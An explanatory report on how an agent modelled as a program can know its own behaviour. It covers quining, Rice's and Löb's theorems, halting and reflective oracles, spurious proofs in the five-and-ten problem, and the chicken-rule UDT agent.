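# Two Ways an Agent Can Know Its Own Behaviour: Asking an Oracle and Reading Its Own Source Code

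## What are the two ways an agent can know what it will do?

In decision theory and computability theory, researchers often model an agent as a computer program, a finite text of instructions that returns an action when it runs. Such an agent can have two kinds of knowledge about itself. Syntactic self-knowledge is knowledge of the program's text and whatever one can derive from it. Semantic self-knowledge is knowledge of what the program outputs, regardless of how it is written. The two are different even though the text determines the output, as a pair of short programs shows.

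```
def P():
    return 1

def Q():
    n = 7
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3*n + 1
    return n
```

Both programs return 1. P does so immediately, while Q starts from 7, halves the number whenever it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and reaches 1 after sixteen steps. A simple scan of the two programs shows that Q contains a loop and P does not, because this is a fact about their text. Their return value is a fact about their behaviour, which programs with different text can share. Scanning Q for keywords does not reveal that it returns 1, so somebody has to work through the sixteen steps to find out.

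Computability theory makes the same distinction. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless the property is trivial (true of all programs or of none). Rice's theorem rules out a general method, but particular cases can still be decided, and Q is an easy one.

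*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a finite implementation, its executed behaviour and a set defined from that behaviour. Its example is a universal interpreter, a program that runs any other program. The interpreter's code is finite and each of its steps is mechanical, yet no program can decide for every input whether the interpreter will halt on it. An agent could therefore have its complete source code and still lack a method for answering some questions about what that code does.

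### Agent programs and world programs

An agent program, A(), returns an action. A world program, U(), contains the agent program and returns the payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives about the simplest possible case, in which U() runs A() and returns 10 if A() returns the first of two actions and 5 otherwise.

The agent here is part of the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that score best. An agent inside its environment has no such function, and its own action is one more fact about the environment. To find out what U() returns, the agent has to reason about a program that calls A(), which means reasoning about itself.

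Decision theorists usually assume the agent has the source code it needs for this. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops an idea of its pseudonymous author, cousin_it, and Vladimir Nesov. In it, A() has access to the source code of both A() and U(). (UDT is updateless decision theory, discussed below.) A program can obtain its own source code by quining, a standard programming construction. It is less clear whether the assumption suits people. *Three questions about source code uncertainty* asks how the theory could apply to a human being, or to a program that does not know its own code, and what sort of uncertainty that ignorance would be.

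### Formal systems and oracles

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a program to check whether a list of statements is a valid proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. It can also prove statements about programs, because we can encode a program's text as a number and each step of its run as a calculation with such numbers. "Q() = 1" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, and PA proves it. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel showed that any sound system of this kind is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved.

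An oracle is a device that a program can query for answers to questions that no ordinary program can answer in general. Turing (1939) introduced the idea in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, where he supposed "some unspecified means" of solving a certain class of mathematical problems. He said nothing more about it except that it "cannot be a machine". A program with an oracle runs as usual until it makes a query, receives a correct answer in a single step, and then continues. Nobody can build such a device, but theorists use it to study what would follow if a certain kind of question could be answered on demand.

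A halting oracle answers whether a given ordinary program ever stops, which Turing had proved earlier that no ordinary program can do in every case. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a machine with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary machine but cannot in general predict another machine that also has the oracle. Turing had already proved a similar result for his own, stronger oracle, showing that no machine with that oracle can determine, for every machine that has it, whether that machine goes on printing 0s and 1s for ever. An agent that queries a halting oracle is itself a machine with the oracle, so it has no general guarantee that the oracle will let it predict its own behaviour.

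A halting oracle can be used as a provability oracle, to determine whether PA proves a given statement about A(). For any such statement, we can write an ordinary program that goes through all the proofs of PA one after another and stops when it reaches a proof of the statement. This program halts if and only if PA proves the statement, so asking the oracle whether the program halts settles whether the statement is provable. The method works even when A() itself queries the oracle, because the search program only goes through proofs and never runs A().

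### Three questions an agent can ask about itself

A third program shows how far provability and behaviour can come apart.

```
def R():
    if halts(contradiction_search):
        return 2
    return 1
```

Here `halts` is a call to a halting oracle, and `contradiction_search` is an ordinary program that searches the proofs of PA and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so the search never stops and R() returns 1, just as P() and Q() do. But proving in PA that R() = 1 would amount to proving in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. PA cannot prove that R() = 2 either, because this is false.

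| Question | Answer for R | Kind of self-knowledge | What can supply the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is my text? | The four lines above, with the code of the search | Syntactic | The program's own source code |
| What does a formal system prove about my text? | In PA, neither R() = 1 nor R() = 2 | Syntactic | A search for proofs, or a provability oracle |
| What will I output? | 1 | Semantic | An oracle that answers questions about outputs |

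For an ordinary program that stops, the second and third questions are closely related, because one can turn the record of its run into a proof in PA of what it returned. They are less closely related for programs such as R, whose runs depend on an oracle. Suppose R's designer added a provability oracle and had R query it about whether PA proves each of R's two possible outputs. The oracle would correctly answer "no" both times, and those answers would not determine R's output.

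So whether an agent with an oracle has semantic self-knowledge depends on which question the oracle answers. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a device no real computer could have, but its self-knowledge is syntactic because it uses the oracle only to find out what a formal system such as PA proves about A() and U(). A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may query that same oracle, so it bears directly on the third question.

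An agent can have both kinds of knowledge. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that obtains its own description and passes it to a reflective oracle, to ask whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. The machine needs its description to pose the question, but it gets the answer without analysing that description. An agent cannot learn what it will do by simply running its own program, because a program that begins by running itself starts a copy that also begins by running itself, and no copy ever returns an action.

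"Syntactic" and "semantic" are descriptive labels here. Papers on these agents mostly use terms such as source code, quining, provability and reflective oracles, and the two words vary somewhat in meaning where they do appear. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls a property of an agent semantic if it depends only on the agent's input–output behaviour and not on its source code, as this report does. It uses "syntactic" more narrowly, for what the agent can compute from its internal state. No program can determine in every case whether PA proves a given statement, so the middle question in the table would be neither syntactic nor semantic under that paper's definitions.

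The podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026) uses "syntactic" in an even looser sense. The host, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament of programs that could read one another's code. Many entrants cooperated if the other program contained a string that, on its own, meant a promise to cooperate, although a program could contain the string and still defect. Filan doubts that this rule quite makes sense on reflection, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program with little computing time.

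### Two test problems

Two decision problems bring out what each kind of self-knowledge is worth. Both contain a copy or a prediction of the agent.

The first is Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb devised it, according to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophers. In the version that Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set out, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either nothing or $1 million. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the opaque box: it put the million there if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. Nozick asks the reader to suppose that the prediction is almost certainly correct. As a world program, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing,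 the problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Since both calls run the same program, the prediction in this version is perfect. U() returns 1,000,000 if A() returns 1, and 1,000 if A() returns 2.

The second problem is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs might be, for example, 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if they choose differently. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating. In the twin version, both players run the same program on the same input, so they make the same choice and each gets either 2 or 1. Demski and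 Garrabrant give the example of two robots with the same source code and past experience, and say it is unclear whether one of them should choose as though it were controlling both.

### How CDT and UDT evaluate an action

Causal decision theory (CDT) scores each action by the outcome it causes, holding fixed everything the action does not cause, such as a prediction already made. Fallenstein and colleagues express this with a variant of the world program that replaces the agent's output with a fixed action, first 0 and then 1. The agent chooses whichever action has the higher expected utility in that variant.

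Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT scores each possible output by its logical consequences, meaning everything that follows in the world program if the agent's algorithm returns that output on the given input. It weighs possible worlds by the agent's prior beliefs, including worlds that the input seems to rule out, and selects the output with the highest expected utility.

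The theories give different answers to the two test problems. Under CDT, the contents of the opaque box are fixed, so the second box adds 1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, and the agent two-boxes. By the same reasoning, it defects against its twin. Under UDT, the output of A() determines both the prediction and the choice, so the agent one-boxes and cooperates.

Philosophers dispute which answer is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes in a variant where both are transparent, because this guarantees the agent $1,000 more, but it grants that nearly all the people who "irrationally" take one box leave with a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory the essay criticises, conclude from the same fact that taking one box is rational, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well agents who follow it do. The two sides agree about the payoffs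 but disagree about whether to assess the single act, after the boxes have been filled, or the disposition that the predictor responded to.

CDT and UDT also require different self-knowledge. A CDT agent needs to know where its action enters the world program, so that it can substitute each alternative there. A UDT agent needs to know every place where the world program depends on its output, including places that don't contain its code. Suppose the agent runs P and the predictor runs Q, a different program that always gives the same output. Searching the world program for copies of P would find the agent's choice but miss the prediction. Dai distinguishes an output's computational consequences, which reach programs that call the agent's own code, from its logical consequences, which also reach programs that call different code with the same outputs. Dai's proposal assumes a "mathematical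 intuition subroutine" that can identify these programs, and leaves how it works as an open problem.

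## What can a program work out from its own source code?

Any program can have access to its own source code. Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938, in what logicians now call his second recursion theorem. Let f be any computable function of two inputs, a program text and an ordinary input x. Then there is a program p such that, for every x,

p(x) = f(p, x)

and if f gives no answer on some input, neither does p. The function f describes something to do with a program's text, and the theorem says that some program does exactly that with its own text. If f(p, x) is the length of p, for example, the theorem gives a program that returns its own length.

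### Building a program that has its own text

The obvious method is to store the program's whole text inside the program. This fails, because the stored copy would need to contain a stored copy, and so on without end. The method that works stores part of the text and calculates the rest. It starts from two lines:

```
me = "rest = " + quote(rest) + newline + rest
return f(me, x)
```

Here `quote` puts a text in quotation marks and `newline` is a line break. The variable `rest` has no value yet. To give it one, we add a line at the top that sets `rest` to the text of the two lines we already have:

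```
rest = "me = \"rest = \" + quote(rest) + newline + rest\nreturn f(me, x)"
me = "rest = " + quote(rest) + newline + rest
return f(me, x)
```

In the first line, `\"` stands for a quotation mark inside the quotation and `\n` for a line break. When the program runs on an input x, it does the following:

1. Line 1 sets `rest` to the text of lines 2 and 3.
2. Line 2 puts that text in quotation marks and writes `rest = ` in front, which reproduces line 1. It then adds a line break and the text itself, which reproduces lines 2 and 3. The variable `me` now holds the text of the whole program.
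3. Line 3 applies f to that text and x.

The program avoids a regress because it quotes only its last two lines and works out its first line as it runs. The text in `me` is just data, and it runs only if f runs it. The University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates how to avoid the regress with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot can have a complete description of itself without containing one.

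Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, builds the same program out of two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The first outputs the code of the second. The second takes this code, works out the code of a machine that would output it, and joins the two codes. Because this construction always works, we can let any program read its own source code with a single instruction, which the examples below write as `own_source()`.

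Kleene's own proof is even shorter. Let S(t, y) be the program we get by fixing the first input of a program t to be y. Let e be the program that takes inputs t and x and returns f(S(t, t), x), and let p be S(e, e). Then

p(x) = e(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(p, x).

Giving e its own text as input has the same effect as line 1 above, which gives lines 2 and 3 their own text. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, recalls that some of Kleene's students asked him how he had found the proof. He replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the assumption about S.

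The construction mechanically converts a program that expects its own source code as an extra input into one that needs no such input. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) compares it to a transpiler, a program that translates code from one form into another. Raymond Smullyan's version of the theorem does this for several programs at once, so two agents can each have the other's source code as well as their own. But the source code alone may not help them predict each other. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that if each program runs the other to predict its behaviour, both go into an infinite loop.

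### Programs that simulate themselves

A single program has the same difficulty if it runs its own text. The following program tries to find out what it will return and then return something else:

```
def Contrary():
    me = own_source()
    if run(me) == 1:
        return 2
    return 1
```

If Contrary returned 1, then `run(me)` would also have returned 1, and Contrary would have returned 2. If it returned 2, then `run(me)` would have returned 2, and Contrary would have returned 1. So Contrary never returns, and each copy runs another copy without end.

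A time limit prevents the endless wait:

```
def Cautious():
    me = own_source()
    result = run(me, max_steps=1000)
    if result == 1:
        return 2
    return 1
```

Here `run` stops after simulating 1,000 steps and reports that it has no answer. Cautious always stops and returns its default action, 1. Let T be the number of steps Cautious takes. If T were 1,000 or less, `run` would simulate all T steps of the copy. Simulating each step takes at least one step, and obtaining the source code takes more, so Cautious would take more than T steps, which is impossible. T is therefore greater than 1,000, and the simulation stops before the copy returns anything.

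Raising the limit to a million would not help, because it would also make the run longer. A different program with a large enough limit could simulate Cautious to the end and find that it returns 1. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, similarly observes that in games between machines that know each other's code, a universal machine (one that can run any program) can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

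### What Rice's theorem rules out

Analysing a program's text might succeed where simulating the program fails. However, Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program text.

Hadzilacos proves the theorem using self-access. Take the property of returning 1, and suppose that `returns_one` always gives a correct answer about it. We can then write this program:

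```
def Rebel():
    me = own_source()
    if returns_one(me):
        return 2
    return 1
```

Unlike Contrary, Rebel would always stop, because we supposed that `returns_one` always answers. If the answer is yes, Rebel returns 2, and if the answer is no, it returns 1. The answer is wrong either way, so `returns_one` cannot exist. The same proof works for any other such property if we replace `return 2` with the code of a program that lacks the property and `return 1` with the code of one that has it.

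The proof constructs a different Rebel for each proposed method, so it shows that every method fails on some program. No single program makes every method fail, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is correct for it, although we may not know which. Some useful methods work for every program of a restricted kind, such as programs without loops or calls to other programs. Other useful methods sometimes answer "don't know".

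Rice's theorem therefore leaves open whether a particular agent can know what it will do. This depends partly on how the agent uses the prediction. An agent that asks a method about itself and then does the opposite is that method's Rebel, while one that does whatever the method predicts makes any prediction correct.

Some questions concern both a program's text and its behaviour, such as whether a shorter program would behave the same way. Hadzilacos shows that no program can list all and only the programs that are the shortest for their behaviour, or even any infinite set of them. If one could, another program could obtain its own text, search the list for a program longer than itself, and then behave exactly like that program. The program on the list would then not be the shortest for its behaviour. So an agent with its complete source code has no general method for finding out whether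 that code is longer than its behaviour requires.

### When is a proof shorter than the run?

When A() halts, the record of its run gives a proof in PA of what it returned. This proof is about as long as the run, so reading it is no quicker than watching the program run. For Q, the proof would state that n is first 7, then 22, then 11, and so on until n is 1 and Q returns it. Each statement follows from the previous one and the text of Q, so sixteen steps of calculation need about sixteen lines of proof.

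An agent cannot use this kind of proof to learn its action in advance. Suppose A() searches through all proofs in order of length, shortest first, until it finds one that establishes what A() returns. A proof that traced this run would need a line for every step of the search, including the steps A() takes to read that same proof, so it would have to be longer than itself. Any proof that A() finds about its own output must therefore be shorter than a full trace of its run.

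Shorter proofs exist when the text has a regularity that lets one general argument cover many steps. The following program is an example:

```
def Count():
    n = 0
    while n < 10**100:
        n = n + 1
    return 1
```

No computer could finish this loop, but a short proof by induction shows that n goes up by one each time until it reaches the limit, and that Count then returns 1. The argument about Cautious is also a short proof about a run that could be very long, and it works equally well if the limit is 10^100 steps. So a program's behaviour can be easy to prove even when the program cannot find it by simulating itself.

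But a short proof may take a long time to find. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more than 10^169 texts that are 100 symbols long. An agent that checked them all for a short proof about Count would do far more work than running the loop would take. A better search would try induction early. This works for Count but not for every program.

### Can a decider foresee its decision?

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues that an agent in general cannot work out its own decision faster than by making it. He models a "decider" as a Turing machine that takes a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. If deciders have no time limit, Turing's halting proof implies that no program can work out what every decider will decide.

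Lloyd then gives deciders a time limit, which depends on the length of the decider's code and of the problem, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. Every decision can now be computed by running the decider until it answers or its time is up. Lloyd adapts a 1965 argument by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no general method can compute every decision within the same time limit. Suppose that all the deciders and problems are numbered, and that f is such a method. A decider g could then take a number k, use f to compute decider k's answer to problem k, and give the opposite answer. Lloyd takes g to run within the limit too, since it only reverses f's answer, so g is one of the numbered deciders. When g receives its own number, it has to give the opposite of the answer it gives. This is impossible, so any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider it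 predicts.

Lloyd draws the broader conclusion that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must "on average" do at least as much computation as we do, and that deciders cannot know their own decisions without in effect simulating the whole process. He thinks this is why people have the impression of free will. But the proof only shows that each general method is too slow for some decisions. It doesn't establish how common those decisions are, or whether a particular decider is among the hard cases. Count is an easy case, since a few lines of proof replace 10^100 steps. Lloyd gives another easy case from a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he used to study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, while his wife knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

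The argument about Cautious applies to every program that predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself step by step, but not to other methods of prediction. Lloyd's argument covers all general methods of prediction, though it shows only that each is too slow for some programs. Neither rules out that a particular agent could, before acting, find a short proof of what it will do.

It is not known whether most programs have such shortcuts. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) accept that a predictor could skip obvious inefficiencies in some machines. They conjecture that these machines are exceptions, and that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation. They try several precise definitions of "most" and "simulation", but do not settle the conjecture. If it is true, a typical agent could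 not work out its action from its source code much faster than by acting.

### Machines that know their own code

Another limit applies even to a machine with unlimited time. Logicians study "knowing machines", which are programs that list statements for ever. A machine knows a statement if the statement appears somewhere on its list. The statements can be about arithmetic and also about what the machine knows. The list includes the truths of logic, the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and everything that follows from other statements on the list. The machine is factive if everything it knows is true.

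A factive machine might have either of two further kinds of knowledge:

- **Knowledge of its factivity:** for every statement, the machine knows "if I know this statement, it is true".
- **Knowledge of its code:** there is a program e such that, for every statement, the machine knows "I know this statement if and only if e lists it".

William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that no factive machine can have both. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) gives a short proof. We can use a method of Gödel's to write a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "e does not list G". A machine with both kinds of knowledge could then reason as follows. Suppose G is false. Then e lists G, so I know G, because e is my code. But everything I know is true, so G is true. This contradicts the supposition, so G must be true.

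Every step uses something the machine knows, so the machine knows G. But then e lists G, which makes G false, and a factive machine cannot know anything false.

This does not prevent a program from obtaining its text by quining. Knowledge of one's code, in the sense used here, is more than possession of the text, because the machine must also know that this text produces everything it knows. Even this is possible if the machine does not know that it is factive. Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) constructs such a machine with the recursion theorem. In outline, it works like this:

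```
def Knower():
    me = own_source()
    axioms = logic + PA + "I know a statement if and only if " + me + " lists it"
    list everything that follows from axioms
```

The full construction also includes axioms stating that the machine knows each of its axioms. We could put any program in place of `me`, but the added axiom would usually be false, because that program would list something else. The recursion theorem guarantees that some program lists exactly what follows from the set of axioms that mentions it. For this program, the added axiom and all the others are true, so everything that follows from them is true and Knower is factive.

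Knower does not know that everything it knows is true, because that claim is not one of its axioms and does not follow from them. The sentence G for Knower's code is true, but Knower never lists it. We know G is true because Knower is factive, but Knower cannot take that step. An agent that assumes that whatever it can prove is true relies on the same step. Löb's theorem places a closely related limit on formal systems.

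Timothy Carlson had earlier proved a conjecture by Reinhardt that a machine can know that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, and also know that it has some code, as long as it does not know which code. His proof needed deep results about infinite ordinal numbers. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explains that the proof was so difficult because his machines had to know that they were factive.

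A machine can also know that other machines are factive. Alexander reports a result from his dissertation about an infinite sequence of machines. Each machine knows the exact code of every machine in the sequence, including its own, and knows that all the machines before it are factive. The fifth machine, for example, knows that everything the third machine knows is true, but does not know this about itself.

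## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own action?

An agent that searches for proofs may prove something about its own action before it acts. This can lead it to choose badly even if all its proofs are valid and their conclusions are true. The reason is a theorem about provability that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P mean "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

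If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The formula □P → P means that P is true if PA proves it. The theorem shows that PA can prove this formula only when it also proves P, though we might expect it to do so for every P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", a consistent PA cannot prove □P → P, because it would then also prove 0 = 1. A closely related limit applies to Knower, the machine that knows its own code but not its own factivity.

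Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof line by line. It uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's method, which PA proves equivalent to "□L → P". Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → P), from the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), which applies line 1 to what PA can prove.
3. □L → □□L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that PA can reproduce.
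4. □L → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the supposition that PA proves □P → P.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L. Since PA has now proved L, it also proves □L.
7. P, from lines 5 and 6.

Löb's theorem applies only when PA has proved □P → P, so we cannot use it in the middle of an argument that still depends on a temporary supposition. The theorem is easy to misread as the formula (□P → P) → P, and a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows why this is wrong. The formula would imply that every statement without a proof is true, and since 2 = 1 has no proof, 2 would equal 1.

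### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. *5 and 10* gives an informal argument for the wrong choice: I always choose the larger amount, so if I choose $5, then $5 must be more than $10, and I should therefore choose $5. Few people would accept this. But a program that looks for proofs can reach the same choice without making a logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant give an example, which in outline is:

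```
def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5

def A():
    search the proofs up to some length for one that shows, with x > y,
        "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y"
    if the search finds one:
        return 5
    return 10
```

A() and U() refer to each other by quining. The agent takes the 5 only if it proves that the 5 is better, which seems safe, because the 5 is worse. Now let P be the statement "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". PA can reason as follows:

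1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds that proof, or another one of the same kind, and returns 5.
3. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false. In logic, a statement of the form "X implies Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore P is true.

This argument proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof, returns 5 and gets 5.

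Such a proof is spurious. It is valid, but its conclusion, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", is true only because the agent does not take the 10. The agent needed to know what would happen if it did. Thinking for longer does not correct the mistake, because nothing the agent has proved is false. Experience does not correct it either, because an agent that never takes the 10 never observes the utility of taking it.

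### How the order and length of proofs matter

Demski and Garrabrant's agent treats its two actions differently, because it takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 if it doesn't. The agent could instead look for any proof that gives a payoff for each action and take the action with the higher payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct payoffs follow almost immediately from the text of U().

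This works only while the correct proof is shorter than the spurious one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, considers a U() that does a long and complicated calculation before it returns 10. The correct proof becomes longer because it has to follow the calculation, while the length of the spurious proof hardly changes because it can ignore that branch of the program.

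The post's main example is an agent that receives a proof from another program, Q, and takes an action if the proof is valid and shows that action to be best. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. Q searches for a proof of the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and otherwise it gets at most 5". If a proof exists, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1. The statement is then true, because the agent gets 5 and the "otherwise" part never applies. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist. So an agent that accepts only valid proofs can still be led to a worse action by whatever chooses which valid proofs it sees.

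Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to what the agent can prove about its own search. The spurious argument has to get from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find this proof before any other", which requires information about the order of the search. To study this, Benson-Tilsen uses an agent with a provability oracle that checks possible payoffs in a fixed order:

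```
def A():
    for a in [5, 10]:
        for u in order[a]:
            if provable("A() = a implies U() = u"):
                value[a] = u
                break
    return the action with the highest value
```

Suppose the agent checks the payoffs in the order 5, 10, 0 for taking the 5, and 0, 5, 10 for taking the 10. If PA proved that A() does not return 10, it would also prove "A() = 10 implies U() = 0". Since the agent checks this payoff first, it would value the 10 at 0. It values the 5 at 5, so it would return 5. PA can prove each of these steps, so it proves that if "A() does not return 10" is provable, then A() does not return 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A() does not return 10, and the agent takes the 5. If we move 10 to the front of the second list, the agent takes the 10.

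Benson-Tilsen shows that such an agent always gives each action either its true payoff or the payoff it checks first. If PA proves any wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent won't take that action, which makes every payoff for it provable. The only orders that lead to the best action whatever the true payoffs are start, for every action, with a payoff at least as good as any possible one. They could even start with an infinite payoff that U() never returns. PA can then prove "A() = a implies U() is infinite" only if it proves that A() does not return a. If PA did prove this, the agent would give a an infinite payoff and prefer it to any action with an ordinary payoff.

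### Uncertainty about the world

A real agent is never quite sure which situation it is in, or that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't prevent the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the same spurious proof about the case where it does.

If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. A small chance that a hardware fault will make it take the action makes the probability well defined, but that probability may be useless for deciding whether to take the action. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be bad, because it would then be insane and do other harmful things. If this is why it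 goes left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

### The agent with the chicken rule

Vladimir Slepnev (the LessWrong author cousin_it) and Vladimir Nesov designed an agent that avoids spurious proofs. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes it in three steps, which we can write as follows for Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def A():
    # Step 1: the chicken rule
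    for a in [1, 2]:
        if provable("A() != a"):
            return a
    # Step 2: find what each action pays
    for a in [1, 2]:
        value[a] = a number u with provable("A() = a implies U() = u")
        if there is no such u, stop without choosing
    # Step 3
    return the action with the highest value
```

The first step is the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Nesov had already used the rule for agents without an oracle, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

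Two lemmas show that the agent one-boxes if PA is sound. They use the world program U() from the first section.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000.

*Proof.* Both calls to A() return the same action, so the payoffs follow from the text of U(), regardless of how A() works.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

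*Proof.* Suppose PA proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 42. By Lemma 1, it also proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000. U() cannot return both, so PA would prove that A() is not 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, and PA would have proved something false. If PA instead proved a wrong payoff for action 2, it would also prove that A() is not 2. The agent would then return 2, unless PA also proved that A() is not 1, in which case it would return 1. Either way, PA would have proved something false.

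If PA is sound, the chicken rule also never triggers, because it triggers only when PA proves a statement that the agent's resulting action would make false. The agent therefore reaches step 2, finds the values 1,000,000 and 1,000, and returns 1.

The argument needs PA to be sound, not just consistent. The post originally stated that a wrong payoff would make the system inconsistent, but this was changed to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Suppose the agent uses PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". The new system is consistent if PA is, but its added axiom is false. It proves that it is inconsistent, and hence that it proves everything, including "A() is not 1". From this and the agent's code, it proves that A() returns 1 at the first check, and therefore that A() is not 2. In reality, the first check finds nothing, the second check succeeds, and the agent two-boxes and gets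 1,000.

The result also depends on PA being unable to prove which action the agent takes. If PA proved that A() returns 1, it would prove that A() does not return 2, and the agent would return 2. We can work out that the agent one-boxes because we assume PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

The agent's self-knowledge is still syntactic, since it asks the oracle only about proofs. Unlike an ordinary search, the oracle covers all proofs at once. The result of a search with a length limit depends on an arbitrary number in the agent's code, while a search without a limit might stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the correct one. With the oracle and the chicken rule, the agent takes the action PA proves best, if PA proves a payoff for every action. In some problems, such as games between players with different programs, PA may not prove these payoffs, and the agent then stops at step 2.

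### A translation into modal logic

*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial by Fallenstein, shows how to find out what an agent of this kind does without an oracle. It uses provability logic, which has the ordinary rules of logic, the symbol □ for "PA proves", and Löb's theorem as an axiom. In the tutorial's example, U() returns 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 if it takes a2. The agent is:

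```
def A():
    if provable("A() = a1 implies U() = 10"):
        return a1
    if provable("A() = a2 implies U() = 10"):
        return a2
    return a2
```

Let a stand for "the agent takes a1" and u for "U() returns 10". From the two programs we can read off

a ↔ □(a → u)

u ↔ a.

PA proves both. Replacing u with a in the first line gives

a ↔ □(a → a).

The variable a appears on both sides, so a solution to this equation is called a fixed point. PA proves "a → a", which is true whatever a is, so the right-hand side is true and the solution is a = true. The agent takes a1 and gets 10.

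By a theorem of provability logic, such an equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, if the variable on the right appears only inside a box. The solution does not contain the variable, and an ordinary program can work out whether it is true. So if we can translate a world program in this way, we can compute what the agent would do with its impossible oracle.

We can describe the earlier five-and-ten agent similarly if we remove the limit on its search. Let f be "the agent takes the 5". The agent takes the 5 exactly when PA proves that it does, because the proof it is looking for amounts to a proof of f. The equation is

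f ↔ □f.

By Löb's theorem, the only solution is f = true, so the agent takes the 5. "False" is not a solution because PA would have to prove false ↔ □false, which means proving its own consistency, and it cannot do that if it is consistent.

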